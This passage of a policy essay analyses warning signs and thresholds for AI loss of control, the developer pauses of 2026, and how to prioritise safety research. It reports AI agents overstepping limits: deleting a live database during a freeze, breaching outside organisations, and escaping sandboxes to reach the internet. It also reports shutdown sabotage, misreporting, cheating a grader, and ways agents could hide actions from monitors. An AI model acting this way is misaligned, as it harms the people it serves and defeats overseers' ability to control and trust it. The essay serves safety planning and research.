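| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal it learned by mistake | Good results in training, harmful ones in new situations |
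| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned | Unlogged changes to the model, declining truthfulness |

The indicators come from four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two tabletop exercises. They are informed guesses about what would precede a loss of control. There has been no serious loss of control to compare them with, whereas Cold War analysts could compare their indicators with the run-up to past wars.

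Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define six warning levels:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1: Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3: High | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or signs that become more frequent or sophisticated |
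| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5: Emergency | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

The levels are hard to apply to real cases. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The think tank's team finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, which also involved concealment and real harm. Those are Level 4 conditions, but the team also calls the incident isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. The definitions don't make clear whether a case has to meet all of a level's conditions or just one.

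The attack on Hugging Face fits the scheme even less well. It began in an evaluation, so on its own it might count as Level 1, although the victim was a real company. The scheme bases the seriousness of the behaviour on where the system was running. Grading each incident by severity and persistence, as Stix and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and they acknowledge three limits: future systems may escape control in ways nobody has thought of, may already be in wide use by Level 4, and may act too quickly for people to respond. Planners can still use the seven indicators to decide what to monitor, but they should write their own thresholds.

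### Who declares an emergency

The think tank leaves the specific actions for each warning level to later publications. A RAND report from July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar gap. It concluded that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem, and governments had no shared way of analysing one.

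Detection and containment both have weaknesses. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Anyone can modify an open-source model without being observed. Ordinary firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a system that has escaped, especially if it has already gained control of a lot of resources.

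Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. Developers should write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

This is sensible advice, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. One option is to base it on how long an incident stays out of control. For example, a developer might have to call a government duty officer within an hour of finding that an agent has entered an outside network without permission. If the developer could not show within the next two hours that it had stopped the agent, the officer would call an emergency meeting, without anyone first having to settle whether the agent was scheming.

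A government can also add AI to its existing emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In September 2025, a Chinese technical committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. With an existing system, officials don't have to work out during a crisis who is in charge, but a system built for floods may be too slow for software incidents.

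Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control. His framework separates response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) from resilience (having infrastructure and institutions that limit the damage). At the hospital, disconnecting the scheduling agent would be response. Being able to book patients on paper would be resilience, and would help even if nobody could find out what the agent was doing.

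### Detecting a faster pace

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat self-improvement as a possible future form of drift. They suggest looking for unlogged model changes, signs of retraining and unexpected changes in a model's parameters. These could reveal a system that was modifying itself without permission, but they would not reveal a company that openly handed its research over to AI, logged every change and then progressed much faster. To detect that, planners need to measure how fast AI development is progressing.

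Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration, which it said in September it had not found. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained is reasonable because progress is uneven and one month of fast progress is weak evidence. But if the pace is already rising, it keeps rising while the company collects the data.

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles every 12 months, so that after t months it is 2^(t/12) times the old pace. It reaches the twofold threshold in month 12. The company waits for three months of data above the threshold, analyses them for a month, and takes another month to decide what to do. It acts in month 17, when the pace is 2^(17/12), or about 2.7 times the old one. Adding up the progress between months 12 and 17 gives:

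(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(17/12) − 2) ≈ 11.6 months of progress at the old pace

The company has therefore made almost a year's worth of ordinary progress between crossing its threshold and acting. Other assumptions give longer or faster overshoots:

| Time for the pace to double | Data needed | Pace when the company acts | Ordinary progress since the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 2.7 times | 11.6 months |
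| 12 months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 20.3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.6 times | 13.5 months |

The reporting calendar alone could produce the second row. If the company counts only complete calendar quarters and crosses the threshold a week into one, it has to wait nearly six months for its first full quarter of data.

If a company takes d months to act after an alarm and its pace doubles every D months, the alarm should be set at 2 × 2^(−d/D) times the old pace for the company to act by the time its pace has doubled. That is about 1.5 times the old pace for the first row but only 1.12 times for the third, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal variation. The faster the acceleration, the less an early alarm helps and the more important a shorter delay becomes. Agreeing on the action beforehand would remove the month of deciding, which in the first row would save about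 2.6 months' worth of ordinary progress.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same weakness in a stronger form. One of its tests is progress at five times the ordinary pace for several months, and three months at that pace would equal 15 months of ordinary progress. The lower threshold, High, gives some earlier notice. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), which links this and the model's other risk ratings to wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. Filters may stop customers from misusing the model, but they do not slow a feedback loop inside the company.

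### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

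OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, but the paper cites no existing rule for responding to an attack by the company's own agents, and OpenAI says it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. So the trigger was partly planned and partly improvised. The large training run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a company post from September.

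OpenAI came out of the August pause with a proper rule. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule has a sign, a threshold, an action and people to carry it out, and it makes pausing the default. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the systems it monitors. The main gap is that the rule takes effect only after the monitoring system detects a problem. In July, the agents' main message board had existed for 11 days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity.

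Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) warned in August that a temporary pause might not be enough. On about 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, going further than its August rule, which was to pause the suspicious activity itself. The company had spent the previous pause hardening and testing its research environments, so its standard for restarting had evidently been too low. A contingency plan needs thresholds for both starting and ending a pause.

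Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time OpenAI cut off internet access, creating what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than having found no route at all.

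The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

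OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is the closest example of a planned trigger, because testing came before any harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said, more vaguely, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Neither explanation includes a pass mark that outsiders could have checked beforehand.

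OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, and seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem. Publishing both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would largely settle the question.

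Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. The company appears to have paused in response to these discoveries, not because a threshold it had announced was crossed.

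Companies were therefore willing to pause in 2026, which was far from certain at the start of the year. But most of the pauses came after agents had reached systems they should not have touched, and they lasted days or weeks. A planner should not assume that a developer would pause before an incident or for longer than this.

### False alarms

An early alarm will often be wrong. Suppose a real danger is present in one out of every 50 quarters, and a monitoring system detects it 90% of the time but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the system would give 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of alarms would be real. It would still be useful, because an alarm would raise the probability of danger from 2% to about 27%. But managers who expected every alarm to be real would soon start to ignore the system.

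The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. For example, operators could pause one suspicious agent for a few hours while investigators decide whether a wider pause is justified. Shutting down a hospital's computers at the first odd cancellation could harm more patients than the agent would.

Poor evidence also causes false alarms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count GPT-4's lie to an online worker as a system independently choosing deception, although a researcher had helped with the task. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When follow-up tests made clear that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often, but not all stopped. The remaining cases are stronger evidence than the original 79 because conflicting instructions are a less likely explanation. A warning scheme that counted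 all these cases equally would reach its higher levels too easily.

### Moving the threshold

A threshold set in advance is useful only if it still applies when somebody crosses it. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge. It did so because of competition, not because new evidence showed that the original danger had gone away. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

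A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most advanced systems may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when every developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. The condition also depends on how far ahead a company believes it is, which is hard to judge because rivals keep their best models secret.

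If several developers shared a threshold, competition would be a weaker argument against stopping, because none of them would have to stop alone. Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that it is important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. The companies had no such arrangement for the pauses of August and September, and each decided for itself.

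Changing a threshold can be legitimate, for example when a test turns out to be faulty or models improve so much that it no longer measures anything useful. To guard against changes made for convenience, planners can require a published reason, approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the change, and a rule that the old threshold still applies to any model the company has already begun to test.

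### Signs only the developer can see

Most of the useful warning signs are visible only inside the companies. Outsiders can't read an unreleased model's reasoning, see its test results or measure how quickly research is going. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A government whose plan depended on knowing whether training was under way would have had outdated information for three weeks.

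Public signs are weaker substitutes. A shorter gap between new models might suggest faster progress, but companies also time releases to suit investors and customers. Victims can report attacks only if they notice them. The Straits Times says OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, based on a review of its own records.

OpenAI argued in September that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies. Companies can help by voluntarily publishing figures, but they can stop just when the figures become alarming. Outside evaluators with regular access would be more dependable, provided a company could not end their access without telling the government.

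A regulator could also require every large developer to report its pace of research and its serious incidents each month, even when nothing unusual has happened. The regulator could then treat a late or missing report as a warning sign and make a named official responsible for sending in inspectors by a set deadline.

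## Whether these scenarios should shape research priorities now

The research behind a contingency plan may have to start long before the warning sign that triggers the plan. For example, an inspector who visits an AI company because its monthly report is late will need a way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals. Nobody has a reliable test for this yet, and researchers may need years to develop one.

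Funders therefore have to decide how much of today's research should prepare for scenarios that may never happen. Some people want to start now on the work that will take longest. Others would spend the money on addressing harms that have already happened and on society's ability to absorb shocks, or on work that would be useful in most futures.

### Research that takes longer than the warning

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a detailed case for preparing early. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within ten years.

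One objection to working on these scenarios now is that people should leave the problems they raise to the much better AI that will exist by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some research should wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, money spent today on searching by hand will help only until the AI arrives.

They would still start work early in three cases. First, some problems may arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the more capable AI that might have helped to remove it. Second, some opportunities close early. Rival countries might agree to share the gains from advanced AI while neither knows who will win the race, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Third, some work, such as negotiating a treaty or training an expert, involves delays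 that even very capable AI might not shorten much.

Delays of this last kind matter most for research. Suppose a new safety test takes a year of recruitment and training, two years of experiments, and another year for developers to adopt it. If a funder waits for a clear sign of acceleration, and that sign comes 18 months before developers need the test, the test will be two and a half years late. If AI made the experiments three times as fast, they would take eight months, but recruitment, training and adoption would still take two years, and the test would be 14 months late.

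*Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published by the news site Transformer, applies similar reasoning to legislation. It criticises the Anthropic chief's plan to require transparency first and use the resulting evidence to write stricter rules later. Amodei himself estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, but California took until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law.

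Early work can also make AI useful sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data and preparing well-defined questions, so that AI can start on a problem as soon as it is able to. During an intelligence explosion, gaining a few months could matter a great deal.

Advocates of early preparation say that little is lost if much of it turns out to be unnecessary. That is true of a written plan or a promise to act if a test shows danger, but less true of research, because a specialist who spends three years on one problem can't spend them on another. Early research may also address the wrong problem, since nobody has built the systems it concerns. The argument from delays shows which research should come first if AI progress accelerates, but not how much of a limited budget it deserves.

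### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may adopt useless or unnecessary measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for more evidence. According to the law firm Wiggin, the 2026 edition considers it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI speeds up AI research.

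MacAskill and Moorhouse use the dilemma to argue for preparing now. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke comes under the kitchen door. The comparison covers only one side of the dilemma. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down, and the customer knows what the policy will pay. A funder of AI safety research doesn't know how likely a disaster is or whether the research will work.

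The dilemma is less severe for research than for regulation. A premature law can restrict people for years and be hard to repeal, whereas a premature research project mainly uses money and researchers' time, and even a negative result may be useful to the next government. Research also produces the evidence that governments are waiting for. It is therefore reasonable to fund research into a danger on much weaker evidence than would justify restricting what people may build.

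### Following observed harms

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the main alternative. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

They call a risk "speculative" if it might really be zero and research could help to find out. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, further observation is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

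Under that definition, calling misalignment speculative is a reason to study it. Astronomers were right to keep tracking YR4 because the danger might have been real and more data could show whether it was. That a risk is speculative is a better reason to delay building expensive defences until the measurements are in than to delay research.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment would lead to catastrophe, because a system has to behave well in minor jobs before organisations trust it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

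The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument. The developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was still testing them, so they had not yet earned trust in a minor job. But the incidents support another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that many of the best defences are outside the AI model. For example, the volunteer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident would have stopped a human criminal in the same way.

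Their research priorities follow from this. They find that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover some kinds of incident more than others. They would fund more work on such questions and more studies designed jointly by researchers with opposing views. They do not oppose alignment work, and say that compromise over research funding is healthy.

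*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that people should not change their view of AI's future because of a single product. Interest in the thesis that AI is a normal technology surged after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people, a reaction the guide describes as strange. A funder who moved money after every major release would make the same mistake and interrupt projects that take years.

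In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI may justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They argue that limiting access to the most capable models would gain a few months at most, because other developers soon catch up, and that governments should use that time to build resilience.

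One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is the fuzzer, a program that looks for software flaws by feeding in large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect AI to become mainly defensive automatically, and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They want security experts to use AI to test these systems for weaknesses, and suppliers to screen orders for biological materials more carefully.

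*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, gives another example of research that responds to present problems. Narayanan's team measured models from three leading companies over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A hospital could give the consistent agent the tasks it always completes, but would have to supervise the unpredictable one on every task. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between the two.

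In the same talk, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think it would automatically lead to superintelligence. AI might greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, which computers can measure, without becoming as creative as people. It would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

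These are good reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would transform medicine overnight, but weaker reasons to leave self-improvement out of safety research, because an AI agent can break into a computer without going through anything like a clinical trial. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

Basing research priorities on observed harms also requires an assumption about the future, that new harms will resemble past ones. Researchers who considered only the incidents of 2024 would have had little reason to study what happens when about 1,200 agents find a way to communicate with each other.

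### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. An essay published by Flux discusses why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on existential risk. One reason it gives is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires much less of them than dealing with immediate harms. This may be true of some executives, but their motives do not show whether the danger is real.

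*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from present harms. According to the University of Zurich, participants stayed alert to present threats even when they read apocalyptic warnings. They were consistently more concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk.

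*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as part of a wider pattern in which people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. The post also notes that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had was probably against the result she found, which makes the result more credible.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the public involved in AI policy. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Together, the two studies suggest that extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harms but may not move many people to act.

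Neither study shows how funders divide research money. A person can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a grant committee has to divide a limited budget between them. A laboratory could move ten researchers from studying bias to studying hidden goals in AI systems without changing anyone's opinion about bias, so surveys of the public would not detect the move.

A donor who cares only about extinction may never have considered funding research on biased hiring software, so a grant from that donor for research on extinction risk takes no money away from the hiring research. New concern about AI could even increase the total budget for both.

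To find out whether spending on loss of control reduces spending on present harms, researchers would need to follow grants and hiring over several years. They could compare funders that increased their spending on loss of control with similar funders that did not. Until someone does this, neither side should claim that the evidence about research money supports its position.

### Work that pays off in most futures

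*Radical Optionality* recommends building government capacity useful in a broad range of scenarios. It starts from a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to control it, governments should prepare to respond to several outcomes without committing to one.

People with very different expectations about AI already agree on some of this work. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in many areas and specific projects that look good across many futures. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies include more research on AI risks, early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

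They don't agree about everything. No policy on open models can be equally good in a world with superintelligence and a world without it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support releasing open models, although they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

An invented example shows when broad work is the best choice. A funder has to choose among three kinds of research without knowing whether AI progress will be slow or fast. The numbers show how much good each kind would do.

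| Research | Slow world | Fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety work | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Work useful only under rapid self-improvement | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Work on present harms | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Regret is how much less a choice yields than the best choice would have yielded in the same world. In the slow world, work on present harms yields 8 and broad work yields 6, so a funder who chose broad work would have a regret of 2. In the fast world, the best choice yields 10 and broad work yields 7, so the regret is 3. Broad work's largest regret is therefore 3, which is lower than that of the other two options, and a funder who wanted to avoid a big mistake would choose it.

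This method doesn't use probabilities, so it would recommend broad work even if everyone agreed that the fast world had only a 1% chance of happening. At those odds, most funders would prefer to work on present harms.

Expected value takes the probabilities into account. If p is the chance of the fast world, the expected payoffs are:

- Broad safety work: 6 + p
- Work useful only under rapid self-improvement: 1 + 9p
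- Work on present harms: 8 − 6p

Broad work beats work on present harms when p, the chance of a fast world, is above 2/7 (about 29%), and it beats work on self-improvement when p is below 5/8 (about 63%). Two funders who put p at 30% and 60% should therefore support the same research, even though they disagree sharply about the future.

### How the payoffs change the answer

This agreement depends on the values assumed for each kind of work. If broad work is worth only 4 in the slow world and 5 in the fast one, it never has the highest expected value. Work on present harms is then best when the chance of the fast world is below about 47%, and work on self-improvement is best above that.

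Broad work would still have the lowest maximum regret of the three options, at 5. But if payoffs rise in proportion to spending, the funder could do better by splitting the money equally between present harms and self-improvement. The payoff would then be 4.5 in the slow world and 6 in the fast one, higher than that of broad work in both.

The result can also change in favour of work on self-improvement. If this work were worth 30 in the fast world because it might prevent a catastrophe, and the other original numbers stayed the same, its largest regret would still be 7. The largest regret would rise to 23 for broad work and 28 for work on present harms. Work on self-improvement would then have the highest expected value whenever the chance of the fast world was above 20%.

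Assumptions about payoffs can matter as much as probabilities, though disputes over probabilities get more attention. Someone who wanted a particular answer about research priorities could get it by changing the estimate of how much good a project would do in a given scenario, and nobody can measure that in a world that does not exist.

A funder can split its budget between different kinds of research. With the original payoffs, spending seven-eighths on broad work and one-eighth on research on self-improvement reduces the largest regret from 3 to about 2.6. The case for splitting the budget is stronger if the first few projects in a neglected area achieve more than later ones.

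Broad research is a good default only if it does almost as much good in each scenario as research designed for that scenario. A project described as robust may not meet this standard. A vague study of AI safety, for example, could help neither a hospital today nor a developer whose research suddenly accelerates.

### What the British government has funded

The Alignment Project, run by AISI, funds alignment research with money from governments, companies and philanthropic donors. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gave the fund's size as more than £15 million. According to AISI, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

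AISI justifies the fund by warning that people may be unable to understand or control future systems. The warning relies on the assumption of unintended behaviour but not of rapid self-improvement. The incidents of 2026 are already enough to justify research into why agents exceed their permissions.

*Strengthening AI Resilience* describes another AISI programme, which awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 to protect critical infrastructure and services that are starting to use AI, such as healthcare, transport and financial markets. This work doesn't depend on either assumption, because a hospital needs to keep treating patients when its AI fails, whether the cause is a bug, a criminal or a misaligned agent.

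The 20 resilience grants could total at most £4 million, so the first round of the Alignment Project was more than six times as large. Critics who want research to follow observed harms might object to this difference, but these two programmes alone don't show that alignment research has taken money from resilience. The resilience grants were seed funding for early work, and governments also fund resilience through other budgets, such as cybersecurity and emergency planning.

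### Automated alignment researchers

AI developers also have to decide which work people should do now and which can be left to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment research AI can already do. The study, conducted with Anthropic, covered ten failures, including deception, privacy violations, reward hacking and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user).

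For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again. The team did not allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and it rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

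On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would achieve half the possible improvement. The team combined the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. With two benchmarks, a method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one and none on the other would average 45%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by fixing only one symptom.

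For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations with a model, the methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

The team also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

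The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not improve their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

The agents still cost far less per hour than the researchers, at about $4 each compared with $150. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

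In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% for alignment on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that audit, so part of the gain may not carry over to other situations. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment beforehand.

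### What to leave to the machines

The study supports leaving some alignment research to AI. Paying people to adjust a model by hand until it flatters users less could soon make as little sense as paying them to search for drugs that AI is about to find. Good benchmarks also become more valuable, because the agents needed them as targets, and improvements from working on a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine them.

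It is much less clear that AI can do the parts of alignment research that nobody knows how to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI could produce convincing research containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. This could happen even if the AI doing the research did not intend to sabotage it.

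Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it imitated a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. The true rate could be higher, because the final check relied on Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and might have missed the same things.

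Slow feedback is another problem. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes 30 minutes to test, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Many scenario authors assume this lag, and it is a good reason for people to work on slow and hard-to-check problems now.

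### Which projects need the assumptions

Several of these projects would be worth funding even if AI systems turned out to have no wrong goals and AI research never accelerated.

| Project | Needs misalignment? | Needs rapid self-improvement? | Value if neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting hospitals, transport and banks | No | No | High, because attacks and faults would continue |
| Measuring whether agents are reliable | No | No | High, because agents would still make mistakes |
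| Automated work on measurable failures | For some failures | No | Moderate, through fewer false claims and privacy violations |
| Finding hidden errors in research done by AI | No | No, but AI must do much of the research | High in any field that uses AI for research |
| Tests for hidden goals | Yes | No | Low, apart from a better understanding of how models work |
| Agreements on sharing the gains from an intelligence explosion | No | Yes | Low |

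These ratings are judgements, and a specific project could be better or worse than its category. But only one of the six categories depends on rapid self-improvement. For most of the others, faster progress would only mean that people need the results sooner. Funders can therefore agree on much of a research programme without agreeing on when, or whether, AI will start to improve itself rapidly.

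The hardest choices concern projects that are valuable only if AI improves rapidly and that would take too long to start after a warning. An agreement between rival countries is one example. A small share of the budget may be enough to sustain such a project by paying a few experts to prepare drafts and maintain contacts.

In their calls for proposals, philanthropic donors could ask every applicant how useful the results would be if AI research did not accelerate, and how useful they would be if AI systems behaved as intended. If the results would be useful in both cases, the project doesn't need a scenario to justify it. A project that is useful only if AI research accelerates and AI systems behave in unintended ways could still deserve a grant, but the applicant should have to explain why the work can't wait for a warning sign.
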